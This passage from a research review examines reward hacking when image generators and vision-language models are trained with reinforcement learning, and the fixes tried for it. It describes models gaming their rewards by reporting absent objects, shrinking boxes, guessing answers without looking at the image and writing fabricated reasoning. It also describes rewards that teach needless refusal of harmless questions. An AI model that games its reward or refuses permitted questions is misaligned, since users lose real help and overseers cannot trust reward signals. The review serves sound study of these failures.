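$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\log p_{\text{yes}}-\log p_{\text{no}}}}=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}.$$

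If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the reward is 0.75.

An automatic procedure rewrote the judge's question using about 200 labelled pictures, without retraining the judge. In each round, a language model looked at examples the judge got wrong with the current question, described the problem and proposed new wordings. The procedure kept the wordings for which the judge gave the correct answers the highest probability. The original question covered only unrealistic artefacts. One optimised version mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements. Without that exception, the reward might penalise a picture that intentionally shows a man with a bear's head.

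The 0.80 accuracy may be too high, because Hong and colleagues do not say whether they kept the 202 test pairs separate from the pictures used to tune the question.

They then added ArtifactReward to each of the existing rewards and tested the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some knowledge of the world. For example, a prompt for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o graded the pictures, and the overall score weights consistency with the prompt at 0.7, realism at 0.2 and aesthetics at 0.1. These results are for the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro.

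| Trained on | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.329 |
| Detector and ArtifactReward | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.382 |
| Prompt-matching model | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.370 |
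| Prompt-matching model and ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.560 | 0.510 | 0.396 |

Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Hong and colleagues expected this drop, since the pictures became less saturated. Adding ArtifactReward to the detector raised both scores.

### Did the flawed rewards make the pictures worse?

Models trained on the flawed rewards all scored higher than the untrained model in every column of the table, including realism. This fits poorly with a diagnosis of reward hacking, which Hong and colleagues define as training on an imperfect proxy that makes performance on the true objective worse. GPT-4o may have missed distorted objects or scored bright colours too generously. Training may also have improved the pictures in most respects while leaving the distortions roughly unchanged.

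Another benchmark supports the second explanation. The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports scores for faithfulness, or how well the pictures match reality. The untrained small model scored 0.764. Training with the existing rewards gave scores between 0.756 and 0.784, and adding ArtifactReward raised them to between 0.876 and 0.930. The existing rewards seem to have failed to penalise distortions more than they encouraged them, which is still a serious omission but a different fault from the one in the diagnosis.

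The harm is clearer in the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters. Training it on HPS raised its aesthetic score on WISE from 0.55 to 0.65, but lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and the overall score from 0.469 to 0.451. The same reward had raised realism in the small model. A crude reward probably helps a weak generator more than a strong one, and is more likely to harm the strong one. Two model sizes are too few to confirm this. Models also did all the grading, so human ratings of the trained generators would test both the diagnosis and the repair more reliably.

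### Combining rewards

Designers often respond to a flawed reward by adding another. An image that exploits one reward then gains less if the other gives it a low score. This protection depends on the two rewards having different errors. HPS and the detector were both poor at detecting malformed objects, so combining them does little to discourage such objects.

Combining HPS with the detector helped more than Hong and colleagues' emphasis on its failures suggests. On WISE, the larger Janus-Pro scored 0.516 after training on both, compared with 0.451 for HPS alone and 0.469 for the detector alone. Adding ArtifactReward raised the score only to 0.523. But the pictures were still oversaturated, and Hong and colleagues found that training with the combined reward continued to favour gains in HPS.

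Results from other generators are less encouraging. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained the FLUX.1-dev generator on HPS and measured it on a new benchmark of 600 detailed prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Training lowered the score from 61.3 to 58.8. Adding CLIP to the reward raised it to 61.8, barely above the untrained generator's score, and reduced the oversaturation without eliminating it.

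Training on a combined reward can also improve one component without improving another. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, trained Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore and text accuracy together. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below the untrained model's 21.70. The weights are hard to balance because the scorers differ in sensitivity. Different weights might have given a better result, but finding them requires more training runs and a way to judge the results that isn't part of the reward.

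### Comparing pictures in pairs

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the reward hacking in GRPO to what they call an "illusory advantage". GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which magnifies tiny differences when pictures for the same prompt score nearly the same. When the researchers trained on HPS, the score kept rising while the pictures collapsed into extreme saturation at around step 160. When they trained on UnifiedReward, whose scores were more spread out, the pictures more gradually became unnaturally dark.

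Their method, Pref-GRPO, replaces scores with win rates. A judge compares every pair of pictures in a group of $G$, and the reward for picture $i$ is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}(x_i\succ x_j).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the judge prefers picture $i$ to picture $j$ and 0 otherwise. The table shows the effect on an invented group of four pictures, assuming that the judge always prefers the higher-scoring picture.

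| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.900 | 0.901 | 0.902 | 0.910 |
| Advantage from scores | −0.82 | −0.57 | −0.32 | +1.70 |
| Win rate | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Advantage from win rates | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |

Using win rates leaves the advantages just as large overall, because GRPO also divides the win rates by their own standard deviation. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they are spread between 0 and 1, but the gap in advantage between pictures 2 and 3 grows from 0.25 to 0.89, even though picture 3 beats picture 2 by only 0.001. Flow-GRPO limits this magnification more directly by using a single standard deviation for all prompts.

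Win rates remove the extra credit for winning by a wide margin. Using the scores directly, a picture that scores far above seven similar ones in a group of eight gets an advantage of about 2.6. With win rates, the top picture gets only 1.5 if the eight have a clear ranking. An exploit with an extreme score would therefore get no more credit than any other winner, which may explain part of the improvement.

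An experiment with UnifiedReward tested the new formula without changing the judge. Converting the same scores into win rates greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures, but raised the benchmark score only from 63.6 to 64.3. The full method, whose judge compares two pictures together, reached 69.5. The new formula seems to have made training more stable, but most of the measured improvement came from changing the judge.

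The full method also had the best scores for picture quality, but those scores are weak evidence that it avoided reward hacking. The generator trained on HPS produced visibly oversaturated pictures, yet it scored higher than the untrained generator on PickScore, the aesthetic score and ImageReward, none of which was its training reward. Wang and colleagues did not ask people to compare the trained generators, but they did ask people to check Gemini's grading on 400 items. Gemini matched the annotators' majority judgement 83 per cent of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 92 per cent of the time.

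Pairwise comparison adds a moderate amount of time to training. With eight pictures per prompt, the judge took 7 seconds per training step, compared with 3 seconds for individual scores. With 16 pictures, it took 22 seconds instead of 5. The method also tolerated some errors in the judge's choices. When Wang and colleagues reversed a random 10 per cent of them, the benchmark score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9.

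Random errors are easier to tolerate than a consistent bias. If the judge always preferred the darker of two pictures, the darkest picture would win every comparison, and training would still make the pictures darker. Developers would not see this in the average reward, because the win rates in a group always average one half. They need a separate measure to tell whether the pictures are getting better.

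### Training the reward on reference pictures

Mao and colleagues improve the scorer during training, much as the storytelling system AREL did in 2018. They start with PickScore and a set of good reference pictures. When the generator's pictures score higher on average than the references, they take this as a sign of reward hacking and retrain part of the scorer. The scorer, $R_\phi$, learns to minimise

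$$-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{references}}\left[\log R_\phi(x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{generator}}\left[\log\left(1-R_\phi(x)\right)\right].$$

The loss falls when the reference pictures score close to 1 and the generated ones close to 0. As with AREL, an exploit such as oversaturation stops raising the reward once the scorer learns to detect it.

Training on the fixed PickScore reward with Flow-GRPO gave a PickScore of 22.82, and training on the updated scorer gave 22.78. Although these scores were almost equal, twelve evaluators who compared pictures for 100 prompts preferred the picture quality of the generator trained on the updated scorer 70 per cent of the time. Revealing this improvement required a measure other than PickScore, and this experiment used human comparisons.

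The updated scorer kept some of PickScore's bias. Evaluators preferred the new pictures to the untrained generator's for aesthetics 72.6 per cent of the time, but rated their quality lower. The study defined quality as coherent structure and freedom from distortions, and Hong and colleagues found that scorers related to PickScore miss faults of this kind.

Text-recognition software cannot learn from reference pictures in this way, so for text accuracy Mao and colleagues instead combined the accuracy reward with a measure of how closely each picture resembles a reference picture. Text accuracy reached 0.91, the same as under Flow-GRPO, and evaluators preferred the look of the new pictures 85.3 per cent of the time. The new pictures followed their prompts better than the untrained generator's pictures did, but were slightly less attractive.

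Their last version drops PickScore. It uses DINO, a network that extracts visual features, and trains a small classifier on those features to distinguish reference pictures from generated ones. The classifier scores both the whole picture and randomly chosen patches, so a fault in one area can lower the reward. This version beat the untrained generator on quality, aesthetics and match to the prompt, with a win rate of 72.4 per cent for aesthetics. Its text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69, a smaller gain than when text accuracy was the reward.

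These human judgements make the adversarial method one of the better-supported repairs. However, its reference pictures came from another generator, Qwen-Image, rather than from photographs or human artwork, so the reward favours pictures that resemble Qwen-Image's, including any faults or stylistic tendencies they share. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references instead, the generator learned to draw anime. Because the reward favours resemblance to the references, it could give a low score to an original picture as well as a distorted one.

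Mao and colleagues also tried limiting optimisation with a KL penalty. With the penalty, Flow-GRPO reached a PickScore of only 21.84 and a text accuracy of 0.80, and its pictures looked worse than those from the adversarial method. They report that a large penalty coefficient held back learning, while a small one did not prevent reward hacking. The adversarial reward also won more than 70 per cent of comparisons against direct imitation of the references, on both aesthetics and quality.

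### Separate targets for each prompt

Some prompts allow higher scores than others. A plain grey wall is unlikely to match a sunset on a beauty score, however well the generator draws it. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, argue that giving all prompts the same target forces some pictures towards scores that no good picture could reach. They write the usual loss as

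$$\mathcal{L}(x)=C-\sum_k w_kR^k(x),$$

where $R^k$ is the $k$th reward, $w_k$ is its weight and $C$ is a target shared by all prompts. In this formula, the value of $C$ cannot itself cause reward hacking, because changing a constant does not change the gradient. The problem is that the loss keeps pushing every reward upwards without a stopping point. A reachable target for each prompt can supply one.

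To find those targets, Ba and colleagues generate 50 pictures per prompt and score them with several reward models. They discard a picture if another scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The remaining pictures form the Pareto frontier. Suppose the frontier for a prompt has two pictures, one scoring 8 for relevance and 5 for beauty, and the other scoring 5 and 8. During training, the generator draws two weaker pictures, one scoring 4 for relevance and 2 for beauty, and the other scoring 2 and 4.

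Optimal transport pairs the weaker pictures with targets so that the total squared distance between their scores is as small as possible. The squared distance from the first picture to the first target is $4^2+3^2=25$, and the second pair is equally far apart, for a total of 50. The opposite pairing would total 74. Training therefore moves each picture towards the nearer combination of relevance and beauty. A designer doesn't have to choose a single weighting of the two qualities for every prompt.

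Ba and colleagues also try to improve the score by removing unreliable rewards. On two sets of human preferences, CLIP predicted people's choices 60 per cent of the time and HPS 73 per cent, while two other models, ICT and HP, reached about 88 per cent. GPT-4o inspects the generator's pictures at intervals during training. If it detects early signs of reward hacking, the system drops the responsible reward and returns to an earlier saved version of the generator. GPT-4o's judgements matched those of human experts in 90.5 per cent of 200 test cases. Once only the stronger rewards remain, the system updates its targets with better pictures from the current generator.

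Average scores can hide damage to individual pictures, so Ba and colleagues counted how often a trained generator's picture beat the starting model's on several rewards at once. With their method, 48 per cent of pictures did so on both ICT and HP, and 17.1 per cent on all four rewards. Training on HP alone came next, at 36 and 13.7 per cent, and no ordinary weighted sum of the four rewards did better than that on either measure.

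Ten annotators preferred the method's pictures to the starting model's 76 per cent of the time, to those from one of the weighted sums 80 per cent of the time, and to those made with HP as the only reward 61 per cent of the time. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from choosing a reward that predicts human preferences well, and less from the separate targets.

The targets can also reflect the scorers' mistakes. If a picture with a malformed hand scores highly on all the rewards, it joins the frontier and becomes a target for the generator. Updating the targets during training also weakens the limit on optimisation, since a new exploit can raise the target for later pictures. The more reliable rewards and the checks by GPT-4o reduce this risk but do not remove it.

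### Keeping the starting noise ordinary

A developer can also optimise a single picture without changing the generator, by adjusting the random noise it starts from until the picture scores higher. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, did this with a one-step version of FLUX, using the aesthetic predictor as the reward. With no restriction on the noise, the aesthetic score rose while HPS and ImageReward steadily fell, and the pictures developed cartoon-like faults.

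The noise contains 65,536 numbers, which should look like independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Optimisation can give them a pattern that the generator rarely or never met in training. Hwang and colleagues therefore add a penalty for unusual noise:

$$\mathcal{L}=\left|\text{mean}(x)\right|+\left|\sqrt{\text{mean}(x^2)}-1\right|+25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{power}}.$$

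The first two terms check the average and the overall size of the numbers in the noise. A checkerboard of 1s and −1s passes both checks, since its average is 0 and its average square is 1. The third term therefore separates the noise into waves of different frequencies and checks that their strengths match those of random noise. In a test that started from a checkerboard, three older penalties left the pattern visible after 10,000 steps, while the new penalty led to noise that produced a clean picture.

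This method leaves the reward unchanged but limits how the algorithm can raise it, much as a KL penalty does in training. After 500 steps, the method had a higher aesthetic score than the unrestricted version and better scores on both held-out metrics. It also beat the older penalties when PickScore was the reward. Hwang and colleagues did not collect human ratings, so the evidence for better pictures comes from learned scores and selected examples.

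They acknowledge that a low penalty does not guarantee that the noise is random. Even when it is, generators can produce malformed hands. If the scorer does not detect the malformed hand, it can still give the picture a high score, and the penalty will not stop the algorithm from selecting it.

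## 2025 and 2026: rewards for answering questions about images

Many questions about a picture have one right answer, such as a number for "How many people are in the photograph?" or a region for "Where is the dog?" In 2025 many developers therefore trained vision-language models with GRPO and the kind of verifiable reward that DeepSeek had used for mathematics. This often worked, but it could fail because of a detail as small as which types of object the scoring code left out.

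### Scoring a box

*Perception-R1* (2025) describes the two standard rewards. A format reward checks that the reply has the required layout, and an answer reward checks that the answer is correct. When the answer is a location, the model gives the corners of a rectangle, and the usual score is intersection over union (IoU), as in *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026). IoU is the area shared by the predicted and correct rectangles divided by the total area they cover.

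Suppose that the correct box around a dog is 100 pixels square and the whole picture is 1,000 pixels square.

| Predicted box | Intersection | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right size, 10 pixels too far right | 9,000 | 11,000 | 0.82 |
| Right size, 20 pixels too far right | 8,000 | 12,000 | 0.67 |
| Right size, 50 pixels too far right | 5,000 | 15,000 | 0.33 |
| Right centre, half the width and height | 2,500 | 10,000 | 0.25 |
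| Right centre, twice the width and height | 10,000 | 40,000 | 0.25 |
| The whole picture | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

The score falls quickly with small errors, and it penalizes a box twice as wide and high as the correct one just as much as a box half as wide and high. Some developers use IoU as the reward. *GuirlVG* (2025) describes an all-or-nothing version, in which the reward is 1 if the IoU is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, the first two boxes get 1 and the other four get 0.

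Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-R1*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to find the object that a phrase describes, using IoU and a format check as the reward. The training phrases mentioned only appearance or position. They then tested the model on LISA-Grounding, where finding the object can take some knowledge, such as which footballer is the goalkeeper. Accuracy rose from 56.5 to 63.1 per cent after 600 training steps, while imitation training on the same data lowered it to 54.8 per cent. No exploit spoiled this result, even though the reward was very simple.

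More elaborate formulas can do worse. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) describes early experiments with a six-part reward for a model that revises its box several times. The reward had 15 adjustable numbers, with terms for improvement, efficiency and stagnation. Its parts partly cancelled one another, and training was unstable. Training became stable with a simpler reward, the IoU of the final box plus a small bonus for valid boxes.

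### Boxes that shrink or grow

Agents that operate a computer have to find buttons and icons on the screen. *GUI-G1* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for this task on two rewards separately. The hit reward is 1 if the centre of the predicted box lies inside the correct box. Training on it improved accuracy, which depends on such hits, but the boxes shrank and their overlap with the correct box, measured by intersection over union (IoU), fell later in training. Training on IoU instead produced larger boxes with better overlap but lower accuracy.

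The table uses a hypothetical button, 100 pixels wide on a screen 1,000 pixels wide, to show how the two rewards can conflict. All the predicted boxes have the correct height. The last two columns show the fix Zhou and colleagues proposed.

| Predicted box | Hit | IoU | Box size | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the button | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| The middle 20 pixels of the button | 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 1.17 |
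| The button and 120 pixels to its right | 0 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.23 |

If a model samples only the last two boxes, the hit reward favours the small one, which is a safe way to keep the centre on the target. The IoU reward favours the large one, which covers the whole button even though its extra width moves its centre off the target.

Wang and colleagues cite this work for their examples of boxes drawn around the entire image and boxes that collapse to a single pixel, but Zhou and colleagues describe milder changes in size. A box around the whole screen would score badly on both of their rewards, because its centre would fall on the target only if the target were in the middle of the screen, and its IoU with a small button would be close to zero.

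Zhou and colleagues' repair adds a third term for box size. For each edge of the box, take 1 minus the error in its position as a share of the screen's width or height. The term is the harmonic mean of the four results, and the full reward is

$$R=R_{\text{hit}}+0.25\,R_{\text{IoU}}+0.125\,R_{\text{box}}.$$

With all three terms, accuracy and IoU improved, and the boxes came closer to the correct size. When the researchers used the size term alone, the model stopped producing valid output. They suspect that the term rewarded bad predictions too highly, which fits the example, where a box that misses the button still scores 0.97. Their finished model reached 90.3 per cent on ScreenSpot, a standard test of finding items on a screen, compared with 87.5 per cent for an earlier model trained on hits and IoU. They had also changed the prompt, the training data and parts of GRPO, so it is unclear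 how much of the gain came from the size term.

Whether a small box counts as reward hacking depends on what people use the box for. A box that is too small still works for an agent that clicks its centre, but someone who uses it to crop the picture to the object loses most of the object.

A reward rule can be harmless even if it marks some correct actions as wrong. A click just outside a labelled box may still open the right page, and the earlier GUI-Libra project argued that withholding credit for such clicks hurts training. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) compared a reward for clicking inside the box with a reward based on the click's actual effect, using 1,745 training items from a website. Neither reward had a stable advantage across three training runs with different random seeds. The errors in the box reward behaved like random noise that averaged out. Some differences of up to about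 1.4 percentage points in one run reversed in another, so a gain of that size from a single run is weak evidence that a reward is better.

### Naming everything on the list

Asking a model to find several objects at once gives it more ways to exploit the score. Shen and colleagues gave their model a list of things to look for, some of which were not in the picture. The reward was mean average precision (mAP), which scores each type of object on how many of the model's boxes are right and how many of the objects it found, then averages over types. The standard scoring code for MS COCO leaves out any type that does not occur in the picture. Reporting an umbrella in a picture without one therefore did not lower the reward, and the model learned to report everything on the list. It also drew the same boxes repeatedly. Its replies grew much longer during training, especially without a KL penalty.

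The repair multiplies the score by a penalty for surplus boxes,

$$R=\min\left(1,\frac{L_{\text{true}}}{L_{\text{pred}}}\right)\times\text{mAP},$$

where $L_{\text{true}}$ is the correct number of boxes and $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the number the model drew. Suppose that a picture contains a dog, a frisbee and a bench. A model that finds all three and adds nine boxes for absent objects has an mAP of 1 but a reward of only 0.25. A model that finds two of them and adds nothing gets 0.67.

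The table shows the results for the model with 3 billion parameters. The test used all 80 MS COCO object types for every picture, so extra boxes now lowered the model's score. The last column is the score on OVDEval, a separate test designed to prevent inflated precision scores.

| Training | mAP | Precision | Recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| Imitation | 18.5 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 26.5 |
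| mAP reward | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| mAP reward with penalty | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

Using mean average precision (mAP) as the training reward lowered the model's mAP on the test. The two formulas were nearly the same, but differed in whether they counted object types absent from the image. When a penalty was added to the reward, the trained model did better than one trained by imitation on every measure. It also began to identify which objects were present before drawing any boxes.

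The repaired reward also helped larger models, raising mAP from 14.4 to 21.9 at 7 billion parameters and from 18.6 to 23.0 at 32 billion. Shen and colleagues warn that the penalty can make a model too cautious. At 32 billion parameters, precision rose by 17 points but recall by only 1. The formula also has a small loophole, because a model that misses the bench can report an umbrella instead without exceeding the permitted number of boxes.

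### Raising the threshold during training

With an all-or-nothing threshold of 0.5, a model gets no extra reward for improving a box that already passes. *Vision-R1* (2026) therefore makes the criteria stricter partway through training. In the dog example, a threshold of 0.75 would still accept the box that is 10 pixels off but reject the one that is 20 pixels off. Wang and colleagues list this change as one fix for reward hacking, since rough boxes no longer earn the reward.

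Stricter criteria helped Griffon-G-7B, which was already relatively good at locating objects, but held back the weaker Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its mAP rose from 17.7 to 26.6 with the original criteria throughout, but only to 23.3 when the criteria tightened halfway through training. *Vision-R1* explains that the weaker model could not meet the stricter standard. If every box for a picture fails, GRPO has no difference between them to learn from. A designer therefore needs to know roughly how accurate a model's boxes will be before choosing when to raise the threshold.

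### Right answers without looking

Answer matching can reward a model for answering from the wording of the question and ignoring the picture, a problem that no change to a box formula can fix. Most bananas are yellow, so "What colour is the banana?" can usually be answered without looking. Suppose a model reads charts correctly 70 per cent of the time but can guess the answers from the text of the questions 75 per cent of the time. Guessing then earns a higher average reward, so training will make it more common. The model will then fail on charts with surprising values, which are often the ones people most need help with.

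*Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition and Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* attributes this to rewards that check only the final answer and give no guidance on the visual steps before it. Wang and colleagues describe related failures in the written reasoning. Models describe visual details that aren't there, make up arithmetic that happens to produce the right number, or repeat the question's premises in a way that looks thorough. These replies earn the same reward as a careful reading that reaches the same answer.

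Wang and colleagues also describe several methods that try to make the model use the picture. DoGe has the model analyse the picture before it sees the question. Vision-SR1 has it write a description of the picture that must pass a later check. PEARL tests whether the model has perceived the picture correctly, and skips the training update for that example if it has not. This is stricter than adding a bonus for correct perception. If a correct answer earned 1 point and correct perception earned half a point, a lucky guess from a misread picture would still earn more than a correct reading followed by a wrong answer, whereas PEARL would not train on the guess.

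### Three rewards for harmless and risky questions

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several hand-written rewards under controlled conditions. They trained Qwen3-VL, an open family of vision-language models, at four sizes from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. Most experiments used pictures with questions that were either harmless and should be answered, or risky and should be refused. They first trained each model to imitate 2,439 examples, then trained it with GRPO on 649 questions. The main test had 320 questions, of which 239 were harmless.

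Their outcome-only reward depends on the question's risk label and on whether the response contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "unable to".

| Question | Refusal | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The answer-aware reward uses similar numbers at half weight, except that refusing an ambiguous question now scores below answering it. It adds a term for matching a reference response written by a larger Qwen model:

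$$k=3\sqrt{\frac{\text{reference words that appear in the response}}{\text{all reference words}}}.$$

The evidence-aware reward adds two checks based on a list of things visible in the picture (19 items on average). It gives credit for mentioning items on the list and deducts points for content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference response. All three rewards also subtract 0.01 for every word, add 0.1 if the response is longer than five words, and penalise heavy repetition.

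### Four measures of reward hacking

Yao and colleagues used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, as their "oracle", or standard of truth. In one test, it read a response and decided whether it was a case of reward hacking, such as a needless refusal or a generic reply. In another, it scored the responses of the imitation-trained and the fully trained model from 0 to 10. They calculated four measures from its verdicts:

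- The reward hacking rate is the share of the trained model's responses that the judge labels as hacking.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, but counts only questions where the training reward scores the trained model's response above the imitation-trained model's.
- The reward-oracle gap is the average change in the judge's score after reinforcement learning. Despite the name, it does not include the reward.
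- The worse rate is the share of questions where the judge's score fell.

If the judge labels 40 of the trained model's responses to 100 test questions as hacking, the hacking rate is 40 per cent. If the trained model's response gets the higher reward on 50 of those questions, and 25 of those 50 responses are hacking, the newly rewarded failure rate is 50 per cent. Hacking is then more common among the responses that gained reward than among all the responses.

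Yao and colleagues found this pattern in several settings and concluded that reinforcement learning was creating new failures. The measure alone cannot show that, because it ignores whether the imitation-trained model had already failed on the same question. If that model refused a harmless question in 20 words and the model trained with reinforcement learning refuses it in 8, the reward rises by 0.12 and the second refusal counts as a newly rewarded failure. Direct comparisons of quality are better evidence. After training on the outcome-only reward, the average score fell by 0.98 points at 2 billion parameters and by 0.64 at 32 billion.

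### Results by reward and model size

The first three numeric columns give the hacking rate as a percentage. The last two compare models trained on the answer-aware reward with their imitation-trained versions.

| Parameters | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware | Average change, answer-aware | Worse rate, answer-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 | +0.21 | 40.0% |
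| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 | +0.22 | 26.4% |

Larger models had lower hacking rates under every reward. But under the outcome-only reward, the judge still scored 54.9 per cent of the largest model's responses below those of its imitation-trained version.

The answer-aware reward is the study's best evidence for hand-written rewards. Average quality rose at every model size, though the gain at 8 billion parameters was too small to matter. The reward uses a crude word count that ignores word order and does not check facts, so a response that calls a collie a poodle could lose credit for only one word. In 2018, word-overlap rewards of this kind had turned visual stories into strings of function words. The models in this study were far more capable and were trained with a KL penalty. Training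 also lasted for only five passes through 649 questions, which may not have been enough for the models to learn to exploit the reward. Despite the higher averages, at least a quarter of the responses got worse at every size.

The effect of model size seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' simulations, in which larger agents often exploited faulty rewards more. The outcome-only reward may explain the difference. Before the adjustments for length and repetition, refusing every training question would earn an average of 0.12 points, while refusing only the risky ones would earn 2.04. A model that can tell which questions are risky therefore gets more reward by behaving well, and larger models are probably better at this. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, by contrast, the more capable agents earned more by blocking the ramp.

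All four models belong to one family, and Yao and colleagues compressed the smallest to 4-bit precision for its imitation training, which may have weakened the model. Most of the improvement under the outcome-only reward had also occurred by 8 billion parameters. These results support only the conclusion that larger size reduced this kind of hacking in these models.

### A reward that favours refusal

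Yao and colleagues deliberately built the outcome-only reward to favour refusal. Refusing a risky question earns 6 points more than answering it, while answering a harmless one earns only 3 points more than refusing it. A model therefore maximises its expected reward by refusing whenever the estimated chance of risk is above one in three. On ambiguous questions, refusing always earns a higher reward, although the reference responses answer them with a short safety note. When Yao and colleagues added ambiguous questions to the training and test sets, the hacking rate at 2 billion parameters rose from 42.6 to 48.1 per cent, a rise the reward had made likely. The rate also rose by 3 to 5 points under the answer-aware reward. That reward does not favour refusing ambiguous questions, so this result is better evidence that borderline cases are harder.

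The outcome-only reward is also biased towards short answers. In an invented example, the reference response to a harmless question has 40 different words. The full answer in the table uses 20 of them, the curt answer four and the refusal one.

| Response | Outcome-only reward | Answer-aware reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer, 80 words | 0.80 | 1.92 |
| Curt answer, 8 words | 1.52 | 1.47 |
| Refusal, 8 words | −1.48 | −0.26 |

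The outcome-only reward gives no credit for content, so every word after the sixth lowers the score. This may explain why more than half of the largest model's responses got worse even though the judge labelled fewer than a fifth as hacking. Shorter, less helpful answers would lower the quality scores without counting as refusals.

The word-matching term reverses the ranking of the full and curt answers. It probably also accounts for most of the drop in refusals of harmless questions, because the rest of the answer-aware reward still favours refusal when the chance of risk is above about 36 per cent. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of rewarding an answer's content. It provides little evidence about verifiable rewards in general, since an outcome-only reward could penalise both mistakes equally and have no per-word penalty.

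Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they used no human annotation and that the judge's biases may affect the hacking rates. The judge saw the reference response that the answer-aware reward trains models to match, so it could favour responses with similar wording. The imitation-trained models had learned from responses by the same writer, so some of this advantage should cancel out in the before-and-after comparison. The advantage is more likely to inflate the difference between the answer-aware and outcome-only rewards.

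### Checking what the model claims to see

The evidence-aware reward had a higher hacking rate than the answer-aware reward at all four sizes. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the keyword check, which a model can satisfy by naming visible objects without using them to answer the question. Naming 5 of 19 listed items would add about 0.4 points to the reward, even if none were relevant to the question.

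The penalty for unlisted words may also be partly responsible. If the list has "dog" and the reference uses "pet", a response with the correct word "collie" loses points as if it had invented something. Yao and colleagues added the credit and the penalty together, so their results cannot separate the two effects. The increases of 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points are only 7 to 11 responses out of 320, and the study reports no repeat runs. Chance is a less likely explanation because the increases appeared at four sizes, but the amount of harm is uncertain.

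For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues also tried replacing the keywords with a model judge. During training, the judge checked whether the chart supported the claims in each response, and the reward rose or fell accordingly. The hacking rate dropped from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. They conclude that visual evidence helps if the method of checking it is reliable and does harm otherwise.

This conclusion is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the checking method, because the keyword result comes from safety questions and the model-judge result from chart questions. A fair comparison would use both methods on the same questions. Qwen3-VL-235B was also both the training judge and the final evaluator for the charts, so a response that exploited a weakness in its judging could earn a higher reward in training and then pass the evaluation. The drop of 1.5 points may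 reflect better use of the charts or closer agreement with Qwen3-VL-235B's scoring.

On the chart questions, when the reward checked only the format of the response, it rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to 1.1 times its own. The difference is unsurprising because format is easy to learn, but it shows that a steep rise in reward can be poor evidence that a model is reading charts any better.

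### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO

To compare training algorithms, Yao and colleagues used a reward unsuitable for deployment. Regardless of the question, it gave 5 points for one exact sentence of refusal, 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. GRPO ended with hacking rates between 48 and 53 per cent across the model sizes tested. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each response with the average of the others in its group, ended at 67 to 68 per cent. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, had a rate of 67.2 per cent at 2 billion parameters and 45.5 per cent at 8 billion.

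Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO resisted because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which limits the effect of an extreme reward. If one response in a group of eight is the exact sentence and scores 5 while the others score −1, its advantage is 2.65 under GRPO and 6 under RLOO. Raising the reward from 5 to 50 would leave the GRPO advantage unchanged and raise the RLOO advantage to 51. Their explanation cannot be complete, because DAPO shared most of GRPO's settings and still did about as badly as RLOO in the smallest model.

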